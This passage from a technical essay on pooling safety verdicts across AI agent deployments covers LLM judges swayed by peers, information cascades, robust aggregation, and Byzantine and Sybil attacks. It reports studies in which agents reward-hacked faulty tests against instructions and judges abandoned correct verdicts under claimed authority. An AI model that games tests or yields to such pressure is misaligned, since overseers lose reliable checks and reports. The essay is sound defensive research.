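When the models judged alone, voting helped, but the panel's false alarm rate was 21.6%, compared with the 8.6% expected if their errors had been independent. After the wrong message, the panel's errors matched the prediction for independent voters. The jury theorem predicts that a majority will almost certainly be wrong when each voter is wrong more often than right, and the message had made most of the models that unreliable, so being diverse didn't help them.

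The wrong message had much less effect on misses. The average model's miss rate rose from 8.2% with silent peers to 22.1%, but the panel's rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%. On the three datasets where Hu and Qu compared the two directions, models that disagreed with their peers switched from "safe" to "unsafe" 75.3% of the time and from "unsafe" to "safe" 16.8% of the time. This asymmetry partly reflects which models were on the panel, since one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, followed its peers in both directions more than 95% of the time.

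A "safe" verdict was more persuasive when it came with a claim of authority. When a supposed senior reviewer declared a harmful item safe, Qwen2.5-7B changed 99% of its correct verdicts and Llama-3.1-8B changed 76%. Two other models changed about a third, and the remaining two changed none. A shared verdict from a vendor's pool is probably more like the senior reviewer's verdict than the verdicts of six strangers, so designers shouldn't assume that peer influence only makes agents more cautious.

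The peers in this experiment were scripted, spoke once and gave no reasons, and most of the models were small. Hu and Qu also tested four OpenAI models on about 40 harmless items per dataset. The wrong message changed every correct verdict of GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8% to 20% of GPT-4.1 mini's and 12% to 58% of the newer GPT-5.4 mini's. Susceptibility therefore has to be measured for each model. Telling a model to think independently is a weak remedy. It restored 44% of the changed verdicts in the one model with enough cases to test.

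Related experiments suggest that peers do more harm than good when they offer answers without evidence. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four small models on general questions. When peers were unanimously wrong rather than divided, the share of correct answers that models abandoned rose from 15.6% to 62.9%. When peers were unanimously right rather than divided, the share of wrong answers that models corrected rose only from 32.7% to 51.5%, although those questions were probably harder. Peers who give reasons can also mislead. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), an agent consulted five peers, some of whom argued for a wrong answer. Most models withstood one or two such peers, but accuracy collapsed when there were three. Longer arguments for the wrong answer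 reduced accuracy more.

### When permissive verdicts spread

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an experiment in which cheating spread easily among AI agents. Vaid gave the agents programming problems that each included a faulty test no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade them to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Of those who saw a shared record in which a teammate's cheat was marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

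Rejecting a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. In another, adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Timing mattered more, since after an honest teammate's warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not marked the cheat as accepted, and 82% if it had. In a pool, dissent should therefore reach other deployments before a shared verdict of "harmless" does.

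Vaid seems to have found the opposite tendency to Hu and Qu, but their agents were in different situations. Hu and Qu's models only had to label items and faced no penalty for a false alarm. Vaid's agents had a test to pass, and the accepted cheat showed them a method that worked and suggested that cheating was allowed. Permission alone had a large effect. 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when a sentence told them that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

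Plausibly, restrictive verdicts spread among agents that only classify, while permissive ones spread among agents when a rule gets in the way of their task, especially once an authority has approved an exception. Neither study tested this directly. Vaid used only programming tasks, ran most experiments on one OpenAI model and usually planted the first cheat. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

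The consultancy's agent is in both situations, since it judges a request and also has to complete it. A separate judge with no stake in the task should therefore give the local verdict. Before connecting a deployment to a pool, designers should test how its judge reacts to false shared verdicts, both "safe" and "unsafe".

### Information cascades

Bad verdicts can spread even if every participant reasons correctly. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch explained why in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). In an information cascade, participants decide one after another, and each sees the earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them.

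Suppose an account is equally likely to be hostile or harmless, and both kinds of error are equally bad. Each of 100 deployments has one private piece of evidence that points to the correct answer 70% of the time.

1. The first deployment follows its own evidence and reports "harmful".
2. The second can infer what the first one saw. Its own evidence also points to harm, so it reports "harmful" too. (If its evidence had pointed the other way, the two pieces would have cancelled out. Assume that it would then have followed its own.)
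3. The third sees two "harmful" verdicts. Even if its own evidence points to "harmless", that is two pieces against one, and the probability of harm is still 70%. It reports "harmful" whatever it has seen.
4. The fourth knows that the third would have reported "harmful" in any case, so the third verdict tells it nothing. It is in the same position as the third and makes the same choice, and so do the remaining 96.

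The pool now holds 100 matching verdicts based on two pieces of evidence. In this example, the deployments settle on the wrong verdict about 15% of the time. If all 100 had reported their own evidence, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 cases.

Good evidence can break a cascade. If the consultancy makes a phone call that gives the right answer 95% of the time, and the call indicates that the account is harmless, this outweighs the two original pieces of evidence. The consultancy should dissent, and the others should follow it, but they will do so only if they know that 98 of the 100 verdicts added no evidence. They can't tell this from a pool that displays only "100 harmful, 1 harmless". Sharing each contributor's likelihood ratio in the pool prevents the cascade from starting.

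### How antivirus firms copied false alarms

Antivirus companies have had this problem with VirusTotal, the service that OpenClaw now uses to check its skills. VirusTotal runs many companies' scanners on a file and shares the results with them. *On the way to better testing*, a post on Kaspersky's research blog Securelist, describes how a German computer magazine created a clean file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it. Kaspersky then repeated the experiment with 20 clean files, falsely marking ten of them as malicious. Ten days later, up to 14 other companies flagged those ten.

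Reuters oversimplified when it reported in 2015 that these companies had "blindly followed Kaspersky's lead". Kaspersky conceded that aggressive detection rules, not copying, had probably caused some of the alarms. A rival company objected in ESET's *kaspersky virus total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) that several of the companies had flagged only one or two files. Still, Kaspersky and ESET agreed in a joint post, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, that false alarms can pass from one vendor to another. Another antivirus company, Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that it had sent testing laboratories two slightly modified clean files and said they were clean. Seven products flagged them at first, and half of all products did a week later.

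Product tests had encouraged the copying. Many testers couldn't examine all their samples, so they relied partly on other scanners' verdicts. A company that correctly passed a clean file could then lose marks for missing a threat if other scanners had flagged it. A pool would create the same incentive if it scored deployments by how often they agree with the shared verdict.

Attackers also learned to exploit the companies' trust in shared samples. In March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus program quarantined harmless printer code because it resembled a copy to which somebody had added malicious code. Microsoft later found thousands of files altered in this way. Two anonymous former Kaspersky employees told Reuters that the company had sabotaged rivals with such files, but Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident. Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied the allegation and said that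 a similar attack had affected its own products in 2012. Reuters reported that false alarms later became much less of a problem, partly because companies grew less willing to accept one another's verdicts without checking.

### Recording the local verdict first

A pool can avoid much of this copying if it keeps each deployment's own judgment separate from its reaction to the shared verdict:

1. Before the shared verdict is visible to it, a fresh instance of the local judge examines the request. The deployment stores the result with the time.
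2. The deployment then looks up the shared verdict and decides what to do. It may change its action, but it sends the pool the stored verdict.
3. Each report states whether it is first-hand, meaning that it rests on something the deployment observed itself. It also identifies the event and the model that judged it. A deployment that is only passing on a warning marks its report as a copy and names the source.
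4. The pool groups reports by original event and counts each piece of evidence once.

Suppose the pool has 60 reports against an account. Forty repeat an earlier warning, so they add nothing. Another 18 come from copies of one model that read the same document, and together they are worth little more than one report. The other two describe separate events, a sign-in with a stolen password and a client who said by telephone that the account wasn't theirs. The 60 reports should therefore count as about three pieces of evidence. Reports from one model about different events should count for more than repeated readings of one document but less than fully independent reports, because the model can make the same mistake in each.

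Each verdict needs a fresh judge because earlier verdicts can stay in a judge's context. In Vaid's study, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. If the pool has already installed a shared rule in a deployment's memory, the deployment's "local" verdict may repeat that rule, so the judge must run without it. Only the judge's first answer should count, because the models in Hu and Qu's study raised more false alarms on a second reading, even when their peers abstained.

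Comparing each deployment's stored verdict with its final action shows how strongly the pool influences its members. If most deployments judge a request harmless but then block it because of the shared verdict, the comparison reveals a conflict that a count of their actions would hide. Hu and Qu suggest giving less weight to votes that change sharply after the voter sees shared context, although they haven't tested this.

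The procedure requires an extra run of the judge, but the deployment doesn't have to wait for it. It can act on the shared verdict immediately while a separate instance, which hasn't seen that verdict, judges the request in the background. To save compute, the deployment can run the separate instance on only a random sample of requests.

Waiting for more first-hand evidence delays protection. If an attack reaches a new deployment every six hours, a pool that requires a second first-hand report leaves the others unprotected for about six hours longer. Antivirus companies faced the same pressure. ESET noted that laboratories received tens of thousands of samples a day and had to automate as much as possible, and it considered a short-term "suspicious" label defensible where a firm verdict would not have been. A pool could similarly send out the first report at once, marked as a single first-hand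 observation, and let deployments hold matching requests for a few hours. The hold would expire unless new evidence arrived, and repeated warnings from other deployments would not extend it.

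## Combining reports when some contributors are hostile or faulty

Storing each deployment's first verdict stops honest contributors from copying one another, but a Byzantine contributor can store any verdict. In the simplest case, the honest deployments all examine the same material and their reports differ only by random noise. Suppose seven deployments examine the same sign-in record for an account, and each reports the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. Positive numbers are evidence of harm, negative numbers are evidence of harmlessness, and zero is no evidence either way. Five honest deployments report 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3. Their mean is 1.0, which is a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. An intruder controls the other two, and both report −20, which would mean the record is almost 500 million times more likely for a harmless account than for a harmful one.

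The average of all seven reports is −5.0. The pooled verdict would be that the record is about 150 times more likely if the account is harmless, although every honest deployment found it mildly suspicious. Adding honest contributors doesn't help, because a liar can always exaggerate more. Two liars among 100 deployments would get the same −5.0 by reporting −299 each.

### Rules that resist extreme reports

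A robust aggregation rule keeps the result close to the average of the honest reports, as long as the number of hostile or faulty ("Byzantine") contributors is limited. Most such rules come from federated learning, where each report is a long list of numbers, but they also work when each report is a single number.

The median is the middle report after sorting. Here the order is −20, −20, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, so the median is 0.9.

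For a trimmed mean, the designer assumes at most f liars, drops the f lowest and f highest reports, and averages the rest. With f = 2, this leaves 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.87. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) applies the rule to models' predictions instead of training updates, which is closer to what a pool does. The result depends heavily on f. Dropping one report from each end gives −3.3, while dropping three leaves only the median.

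The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. To find it, a computer starts from the plain average, then repeatedly takes a weighted average in which each report's weight is one divided by its distance from the current estimate. In the example, the estimate moves from −5.0 to −1.9 to −0.3 and on towards 0.9, because the liars' weight shrinks at each step. For single numbers, the geometric median is the same as the ordinary median. The two can differ when a report has several parts, such as separate scores for severity and confidence, because the geometric median treats the whole report as one point.

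Krum picks the report with the closest neighbours. In the version that Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) analyse in *Fixing by Mixing*, each of the n reports is scored by summing its squared distances to the nearest n − f reports, including itself, and Krum returns the report with the lowest score. With n = 7 and f = 2, the report of 1.0 scores 0.20, its neighbours 0.9 and 1.1 each score 0.25, and each −20 scores more than 1,300, so Krum returns 1.0. The original version, which *Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities* (2023) sets out, uses only the n − f − 2 nearest other reports and would produce a tie between 0.9 and 1.1 in this example. A variant called MultiKrum averages several of the best-scoring reports.

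### Liars who stay within the honest range

All of these rules discount reports that are far from the rest, so a careful liar sends a report that an honest deployment could have sent. The table shows the results when both liars report 0.7, the lowest honest value. The mean of the honest reports is 1.0 throughout.

| Rule | Both liars report −20 | Both liars report 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −5.0 | 0.91 |
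| Median | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Trimmed mean (two from each end) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 0.7 or 0.9 (a tie) |
| MultiKrum (best five) | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The median and the trimmed mean give the same result for both lies. Krum and MultiKrum, which were perfect against the crude lie, do worst against the subtle one. If both liars report 0.75, Krum returns 0.75. The plain average does best against the subtle lie, but a designer can't assume that liars will be subtle.

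The remaining error is small because the honest reports are close together. Even MultiKrum's 0.80 means a likelihood ratio of 2.2 instead of 2.7, a difference that matters only in borderline cases. Liars gain influence when honest reports are spread out. Allouah and colleagues use an example in which half the honest contributors report −1 and the other half report +1. With six honest contributors and one liar who reports +1, the median, the geometric median and Krum all return +1, although the honest mean is 0. The trimmed mean returns 0.2.

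### Measuring robustness

Allouah and colleagues turned this observation into a definition. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any reports x₁, …, xₙ and any set S containing n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ × (1/|S|) × (sum over i in S of ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²)

- n is the number of reports, and f, which must be less than n/2, is the number of Byzantine contributors that the rule should withstand.
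- xᵢ is the report of contributor i, either a single number or a list.
- S is a group of reports that could be the honest ones, and |S| is its size, n − f.
- x̄_S is the mean of the reports in S.
- ‖ ‖ is distance. For single numbers it is the absolute difference.
- κ (kappa) is the robustness coefficient, and smaller is better.

The squared error is at most κ times the variance of the honest reports. This bound must hold for every possible S because nobody knows which contributors are honest. If the honest reports are identical, their variance is zero, so the rule must return exactly their common value.

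That requirement explains why f must be below one half. If half the reports are 0 and half are 1, either half could be the honest one. The rule would have to return 0 in one case and 1 in the other, but it receives the same reports in both.

Some error is unavoidable even with fewer liars. Suppose five of seven reports are 0, the other two are 1, and up to two contributors may be liars. The five zeros could be the honest reports, so the rule must return 0. But the honest reports could also be the two ones and three of the zeros, whose mean is 0.4. The squared error is then 0.16 and the variance is 0.24, so κ must be at least 2/3. In general, no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f).

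For the trimmed mean, Allouah and colleagues prove a κ of 6f/(n − 2f) × (1 + f/(n − 2f)). In the first example this is 6.7, and the honest variance is 0.04, so the error can't exceed 0.52. The actual error was 0.13. The guarantee improves when liars are a smaller share of the pool. For 100 deployments with at most ten liars, the proven limits are:

| Rule | κ | Largest possible error, in honest standard deviations |
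|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| MultiKrum (best 90) | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Median, geometric median | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Krum | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| Limit for any rule | 0.125 | 0.35 |

The figures for Krum and MultiKrum come from Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, although practitioners had long preferred it to Krum, and showed that some earlier coefficients described as tight were too pessimistic. The table therefore ranks the rules by the limits proved so far, and a rule may do better than its limit. The trimmed mean still has an advantage when liars are few, because its κ falls towards zero as f/n does, whereas κ for the median, the geometric median and Krum never falls below one third if there is even one liar.

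Robust rules can also be wrong when nobody lies. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) gives an example of skewed honest values with a mean of 1.5 but a median of 1.26. Reports about an attack may well be skewed like this, with most deployments seeing slight evidence and a few seeing a lot. All the guarantees above also weaken when honest deployments have real differences.

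### Panels of AI judges

In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) tested the geometric median on panels of AI judges. The judges on a panel all score the same answer, so this is close to the simple case. The researchers had 13 open-weight models (4 to 675 billion parameters) rate the quality of answers from three benchmarks. They formed four panels of three judges, replaced a random share of the individual scores with bad ones, and compared each panel's combined score with a reference score from human raters or GPT-4.

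The largest difference between the methods came from corrupted scores far outside the scale. On a benchmark scored from 0 to 4, with 40% of scores corrupted, the plain average had a typical error of about 4,951, compared with about 9.2 for the geometric median. A simple check that each score is between 0 and 4 would have removed most of this difference.

A harder test replaced each part of a corrupted score with either the top or the bottom value of the scale. With 30% of scores corrupted this way, a panel with 38 billion total parameters had an error of 1.18 using the geometric median and about 1.45 using the average. A single judge with 675 billion parameters, corrupted at the same rate, had an error of 1.55. Taking the median of each part separately did worse than the geometric median on this test, but about as well on the others. When the corrupted scores were all zeros or inverted versions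 of the true scores, the choice between average and geometric median made little difference.

Without corruption, this protection added little error. The geometric median's error was typically 0.9% higher than the average's, and at most 6.4% higher. When Acharya and colleagues added unbiased noise instead of bad scores, the average was slightly better, as expected from theory.

Their data also show that a pool needs protection even if it has no hostile contributors. Some judges produced output that the software couldn't read and recorded as zeros. This happened in 0.6% of cases on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, where the rate for the smallest model was 33%.

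A panel of three can withstand only one bad score. If each score is bad 30% of the time, independently of the others, two or three are bad in 22% of cases. More judges would help if their failures were independent, but the geometric median fails when most of the panel makes the same mistake, just as it does when most of the panel is hostile. The experiment measured quality scores, so its error figures don't apply to safety verdicts. The comparison between the rules should still hold if a pool's bad reports are biased in similar ways.

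### Votes or graded evidence

A pool can also limit liars by accepting only yes-or-no votes. With the example detector, a flag adds 4.6 to the sum of log likelihood ratios and a non-flag subtracts 3.0. A liar can therefore change the sum by at most about 7.5, by reversing a vote. But yes-or-no votes contain less information than graded reports, as the sensor studies showed.

Clipping is a compromise in which the pool accepts graded reports but replaces any that exceed a cap with the cap itself. With a cap of 3 in either direction, the two reports of −20 become −3 and the average of the seven rises from −5.0 to −0.14. With a cap of 1.5, the average is 0.29, which at least has the right sign, but that cap would also reduce an honest likelihood ratio of 95 to 4.5. A variant called centred clipping, which *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (2023) lists among the robust rules, limits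 each report's distance from a reference value. With the median as the reference and a limit of 0.5, the average is 0.83.

A reasonable cap is the strongest claim that a contributor's records could support. If a detector has raised no false alarms in 3,000 checked harmless cases, its false-alarm rate is probably below 0.1%. A likelihood ratio much above 1,000 would need more evidence, so the cap on natural log ratios could be about 7.

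Clipping should supplement a robust rule, because it still limits the result when the robust rule fails. If four of the seven reports were false reports of −20, the median would be −20 without a cap and −3 with a cap of 3. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (2023) points out that Krum always returns one of the reports it receives and that the geometric median always stays within their span. Capping the reports therefore also caps the result, however many contributors lie.

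When deployments hold separate evidence, the pool adds their log ratios instead of averaging them. It can still check whether f liars could have caused an alarm by dropping the f highest reports and adding up the rest. This sum can't be higher than the total of the honest reports, so if it still justifies blocking, the honest evidence alone does too. Dropping the f lowest reports instead gives an upper limit on the honest total. In the example, with a cap of 3, the honest total must be between −3.4 and 5.0, and it is 5.0.

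This cautious test can discard the one deployment that has strong evidence. If only one deployment has telephoned the account's real owner, its report will look like an outlier. The pool should then ask for the evidence itself, such as a record of the call, because no method of combining the numbers can distinguish a well-informed deployment from a dishonest one.

### What a pool can learn as more reports are false

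Restricting contributors to votes doesn't remove the one-half limit. Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, prove this for a fusion centre, the part of a sensor network that receives all the votes. The proof takes four steps:

1. An honest sensor flags a harmful case with probability D and a harmless one with probability F. The sensors err independently, and the centre doesn't know which of them are Byzantine.
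2. A share α of the sensors invert their votes. If the case is harmful, a vote reads "harmful" with probability (1 − α)D + α(1 − D). If the case is harmless, the probability is (1 − α)F + α(1 − F).
3. The difference between these probabilities is (1 − 2α)(D − F). At α = ½ it is zero, because both probabilities are exactly one half.
4. Every pattern of votes is then equally likely whether the case is harmful or not. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the centre is left with its base rate, however many votes it receives.

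The loss begins long before one half. This is how much a single flag is worth with the example detector:

| Share of votes inverted | Flagged if harmful | Flagged if harmless | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 1% | 95 |
| 10% | 86% | 10.8% | 8.0 |
| 30% | 68% | 30.4% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 |

If a tenth of the contributors invert their votes, the consultancy should require three independent flags instead of two before blocking a request. A tenth is enough to raise the threshold because honest contributors rarely flag harmless requests, so most flags on those requests come from the inverted votes.

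An attacker can sometimes do better than inverting every vote. One who doesn't know the centre's rule may try to make as many votes wrong as possible. Under the conditions that Kailkhura and colleagues derive, such an attacker at the consultancy's base rate should always vote "harmful", because almost all cases there are harmless and a false flag is nearly always an error. An attacker who controls more than half the votes shouldn't invert all of them, because the centre could then learn to read them backwards. *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2014) shows that partial inversion is enough. An attacker with 80% of the sensors, for instance, can blind the centre by inverting each vote with a probability of 62.5%.

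A deployment can get past the one-half limit only with information from outside the pool, such as its own checked cases.

### Agreement without a central pool

The limit is one half if every deployment trusts a central pool to combine the reports and send everyone the same result. A vendor that serves its own customers can usually run such a pool. Rival companies may not trust any one company among them to run it, in which case the deployments have to agree by exchanging messages. That is harder, because a dishonest deployment can send different reports to different deployments.

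Lamport and colleagues proved that agreement with unsigned messages is possible only if more than two thirds of the participants are loyal. One traitor among three is too many, as in the earlier example of the commander and two lieutenants. A larger group in which a third are traitors also fails, because it can be treated as three blocks that behave like the commander and lieutenants.

Digital signatures help because they let one participant prove what another sent. *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* (Abraham, Devadas and colleagues, 2017) describes a protocol in which every participant forwards the leader's signed proposal to the others. If the leader signs two different proposals, this forwarding exposes it, and nobody commits to either. The protocol works if fewer than half the participants are Byzantine and messages arrive within a known time.

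Without such a time limit, the stricter bound applies even with signatures. A deployment can't wait for all n replies, because f liars may never answer, so it has to decide after receiving n − f of them. But the f missing replies might be honest but slow, and f of those that arrived might be lies. In that case, the honest replies outnumber the lies only if n − 2f is greater than f, so f must be less than n/3. With 100 deployments, 33 liars leave at worst 34 honest replies against 33 lies, while 34 liars could leave 32 against 34. Recent protocols, such as those in *From Few to Many Faults* (2025), have the same limits.

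| Network design | Byzantine share must be below |
|---|---|
| Trusted central pool | One half |
| No centre, signed messages, guaranteed delivery time | One half |
| No centre, unsigned messages, guaranteed delivery time | One third |
| No centre, no guaranteed delivery time, signed or not | One third |

These limits assume that every deployment can reach every other one. If each receives reports from only a few neighbours, the limits also depend on which deployments are connected. Chen, Kar and Moura (2018), in *The Internet of Things*, describe a method for such networks in which each device discards the most extreme values from its neighbours before updating its own.

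The limits also assume participants follow the protocol exactly, which language models may not do. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random starting number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of the honest agents' starting numbers. In each round, every agent sent all the others a proposal and a reason. A run ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents had no reason to prefer one number to another.

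The groups reached a valid agreement in only 41.6% of the 600 runs without a Byzantine agent. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of 4 succeeded more often than groups of 16 (46.6% against 33.3%). Warning the larger model that Byzantine agents might be present lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. When Berdoz and colleagues added one to four real Byzantine agents to eight honest ones, success fell further. The groups usually failed to finish, and rarely settled on a wrong number. These Byzantine agents were also weaker than the theory allows, because they had to send everyone the same message.

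Stronger models may do better than these two small ones, but there is little reason to have models reach agreement through conversation. If no agents lied, ordinary code could solve the task in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number proposed. Deployments should use language models to judge cases and a conventional protocol to agree on the result.

### One attacker with many deployments

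Every limit above is a share of the contributors, and an attacker may be able to exceed it by registering fake ones. Against 100 honest deployments, 50 fake ones make up a third of the total and 100 make up half. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. Berdoz and colleagues excluded it from their experiment, and the proofs about sensors and generals assume a fixed list of participants.

Chen and colleagues recommend authentication, which keeps unverified devices from sending data to the centre. But it doesn't stop a paying customer from opening 50 accounts, or an intruder from taking over a real customer's 40 deployments. A pool can limit both by counting each customer once, however many deployments it runs. An honest customer loses little by this if its deployments all use the same model, since their reports together add little more information than one would. The pool can also give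 new customers little weight until they have a record, although this only delays a patient attacker.

What matters is the share of liars among the deployments that report on a case, which can be much higher than their share of the whole pool. Suppose an intruder controls 10 of 100 deployments. If only seven honest deployments have met a certain account, and all ten liars report on it, the liars supply 10 of the 17 reports. When the evidence can be passed around, as with the sign-in record, the pool can choose the reporters itself. If it asks 15 of the 100 deployments at random, the chance that liars form a majority is less than 1 in 500,000. It can't do this when only a few deployments have seen the evidence, so a verdict based on a handful of volunteers needs a tight cap or independent confirmation.

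## Allowing for honest differences between deployments

Discounting extreme reports is fairly safe when honest deployments examine the same sign-in record. It is riskier for questions about a kind of request, because honest sites can have very different experiences with it. Suppose ten deployments grade requests to add outsiders to private channels, from 0 (always harmless here) to 10 (always harmful here). Eight consultancies report 0. Two firms that never work with outsiders report 10, because every such request they received came from an attacker. The pool then contains eight matching reports and two extreme ones, just as it would if the two firms were lying.

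### The same reports in two different worlds

If the designer allows for up to two liars, these ten reports fit at least two worlds:

- The two firms are hostile and the eight consultancies are honest. The honest average is 0.
- The two firms are honest, and an intruder who wants to hide the attack controls two of the "consultancies". The honest average is 2.5.

The pool receives the same ten numbers in both worlds, so any rule has to give the same answer in both. The correct answer is 2.5 if the firms are honest and 0 if they are hostile, so choosing either value risks an error of 2.5. The best compromise, 1.25, is off by 1.25 either way.

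Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved a general version of this argument for federated learning. With any training method, the error can be as large as a constant times the hostile share times the variance between honest participants, however long the training runs. They point out that the server can't tell whether a strange update is an attack or comes from a participant with valuable specialised data. The proof assumes that the server has only the participants' messages, so the limit need not apply to a pool that can also inspect the firms' logs or telephone their staff.

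### How differences lower the breakdown point

Honest differences also reduce the number of liars that a method can withstand. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved this for federated learning in which each participant sends a gradient. This is a list of numbers describing how the error on the participant's own data changes as the shared model changes, and so which adjustment would reduce that error fastest. Their measure of honest differences is (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity, which requires that for every possible model θ

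(1/|H|) × (sum over i in H of ‖∇L_i(θ) − ∇L_H(θ)‖²) ≤ G² + B² × ‖∇L_H(θ)‖²

- H is the set of honest participants, and |H| is their number.
- L_i(θ) is the error of model θ on participant i's data, and L_H(θ) is the average of these errors over H.
- ∇ marks the gradient, so ∇L_H(θ) is the average honest gradient.
- G² limits the disagreement that remains at the best model for the honest group, where the average gradient is zero.
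- B² limits how fast the disagreement grows as the model moves away from that point.

Earlier analyses mostly assumed that B is zero, which fails even in simple cases. Suppose two participants fit a line through the origin with slope θ. One has a data point at (1, 0), so its gradient is θ. The other has a data point at (0, 1), which every slope fits equally badly, so its gradient is always 0. The variance of the two gradients is θ²/4, which exceeds any fixed G² when θ is large enough. With G = 0 and B = 1, the condition holds with equality for every slope.

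Allouah and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a limited error unless the hostile share f/n is below 1/(2 + B²). This is the breakdown point. Below it, the guaranteed error can't be smaller than

(1/8μ) × f·G² / (n − (2 + B²)f)

where μ describes how sharply the average error rises around the best model. For 100 participants, the factor that depends on f is:

| Hostile participants | B² = 0: f/(n − 2f) | B² = 2: f/(n − 4f) |
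|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 24 | 0.46 | 6.0 |
| 25 | 0.50 | No limit |
| 40 | 2.0 | No limit |

With B² = 2, the breakdown point falls from 50% to 25%, and doubling the liars from 10 to 20 makes the minimum error six times as large.

An example shows where the 25% comes from. Suppose 25 of 100 participants are hostile. Among the 75 honest ones, 25 have a gradient of 1 and the other 50 have a gradient of 0, because the disputed part of the model doesn't affect their data. The honest average is 1/3 and the variance is 2/9, exactly twice the square of the average, so B² = 2 allows this. If the 25 hostile participants send gradients of -1, the pool contains two equal groups pulling in opposite directions, and the remaining 50 participants, though honest, favor neither side.

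Allouah and colleagues also saw robust rules break down early in practice. They trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits with ten honest participants, each with images of only one digit, and one to nine hostile participants that sent reversed gradients. All four robust rules they tried failed once the hostile share exceeded a quarter.

Practical rules may lose their guarantees earlier. The known guarantee for training with a robust rule requires κB² < 1, where κ is the rule's robustness coefficient. For the trimmed mean with ten liars among 100, the proven κ is 0.84, so the guarantee holds only for B² below about 1.2. At B² = 2 it no longer applies, although ten liars are far below the theoretical limit of 25.

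### From gradients to safety reports

These results apply most directly when deployments jointly train one detector. If deployments only submit finished judgments, the two-world argument and the link between honest variance and error still hold. The 25% figure doesn't apply, because B compares disagreement with the average gradient during training, and a single report on a kind of request has no equivalent to that gradient.

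The cause of the early breakdown has an equivalent in a pool of deployments, where liars also have to match only the honest deployments with relevant experience. But the theorem describes the worst case, and real differences between sites may help an attacker less.

More data at each site solves only part of the problem. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson et al., 2026) identifies the sources of G and B when participants fit linear models. G² comes from sampling noise and real differences between the participants' correct models, while B² comes from sampling noise alone and shrinks in proportion to the number of fresh examples per round. With enough examples, training can withstand any hostile share below one half, but the error from real differences remains.

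Their analysis assumes that every site's inputs have the same standardised spread. This does not hold for the two participants in the line-fitting example, and it would not hold for deployments that receive different kinds of requests. Longer records would make the consultancy's and the payroll office's reports more precise, but the reports would still disagree.

### Liars who copy an honest site

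Karimireddy and colleagues designed a "mimic" attack that exploits differences between honest participants without sending any message that looks false. All the hostile participants copy one honest participant, so that participant's data counts several times. To choose whom to copy, the attackers watch the first part of training, find the direction in which honest updates vary most, and pick the participant furthest out in that direction. A filter that judges updates by their content can't reject the copies without also rejecting the original.

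They tested the attack on handwritten digits with 25 participants, five of them hostile. The table gives the accuracy of the trained model. The last column gives the accuracy with bucketing, a remedy described below.

| Rule | Similar honest data | Different honest data | Different honest data, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Centred clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% | 92.6% |
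| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Median | 90.8% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% | 53.2% |

The plain average did best because it gives five copies no more than their share of the weight. Some robust rules did badly even without an attacker. When some digits were much rarer than others and each participant had only some of them, the median reached 80.4% accuracy, compared with 98.8% for the average. Models trained with the rules that did badly had learned only the two or three most common digits.

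In a pool, an intruder with 20 accounts could repeat the payroll office's reports. Hiding reports until everyone has submitted makes exact copying harder, but an intruder who knows what payroll offices usually report can imitate them without seeing one. Counting each customer once is the better defence here too.

### Mixing reports before combining them

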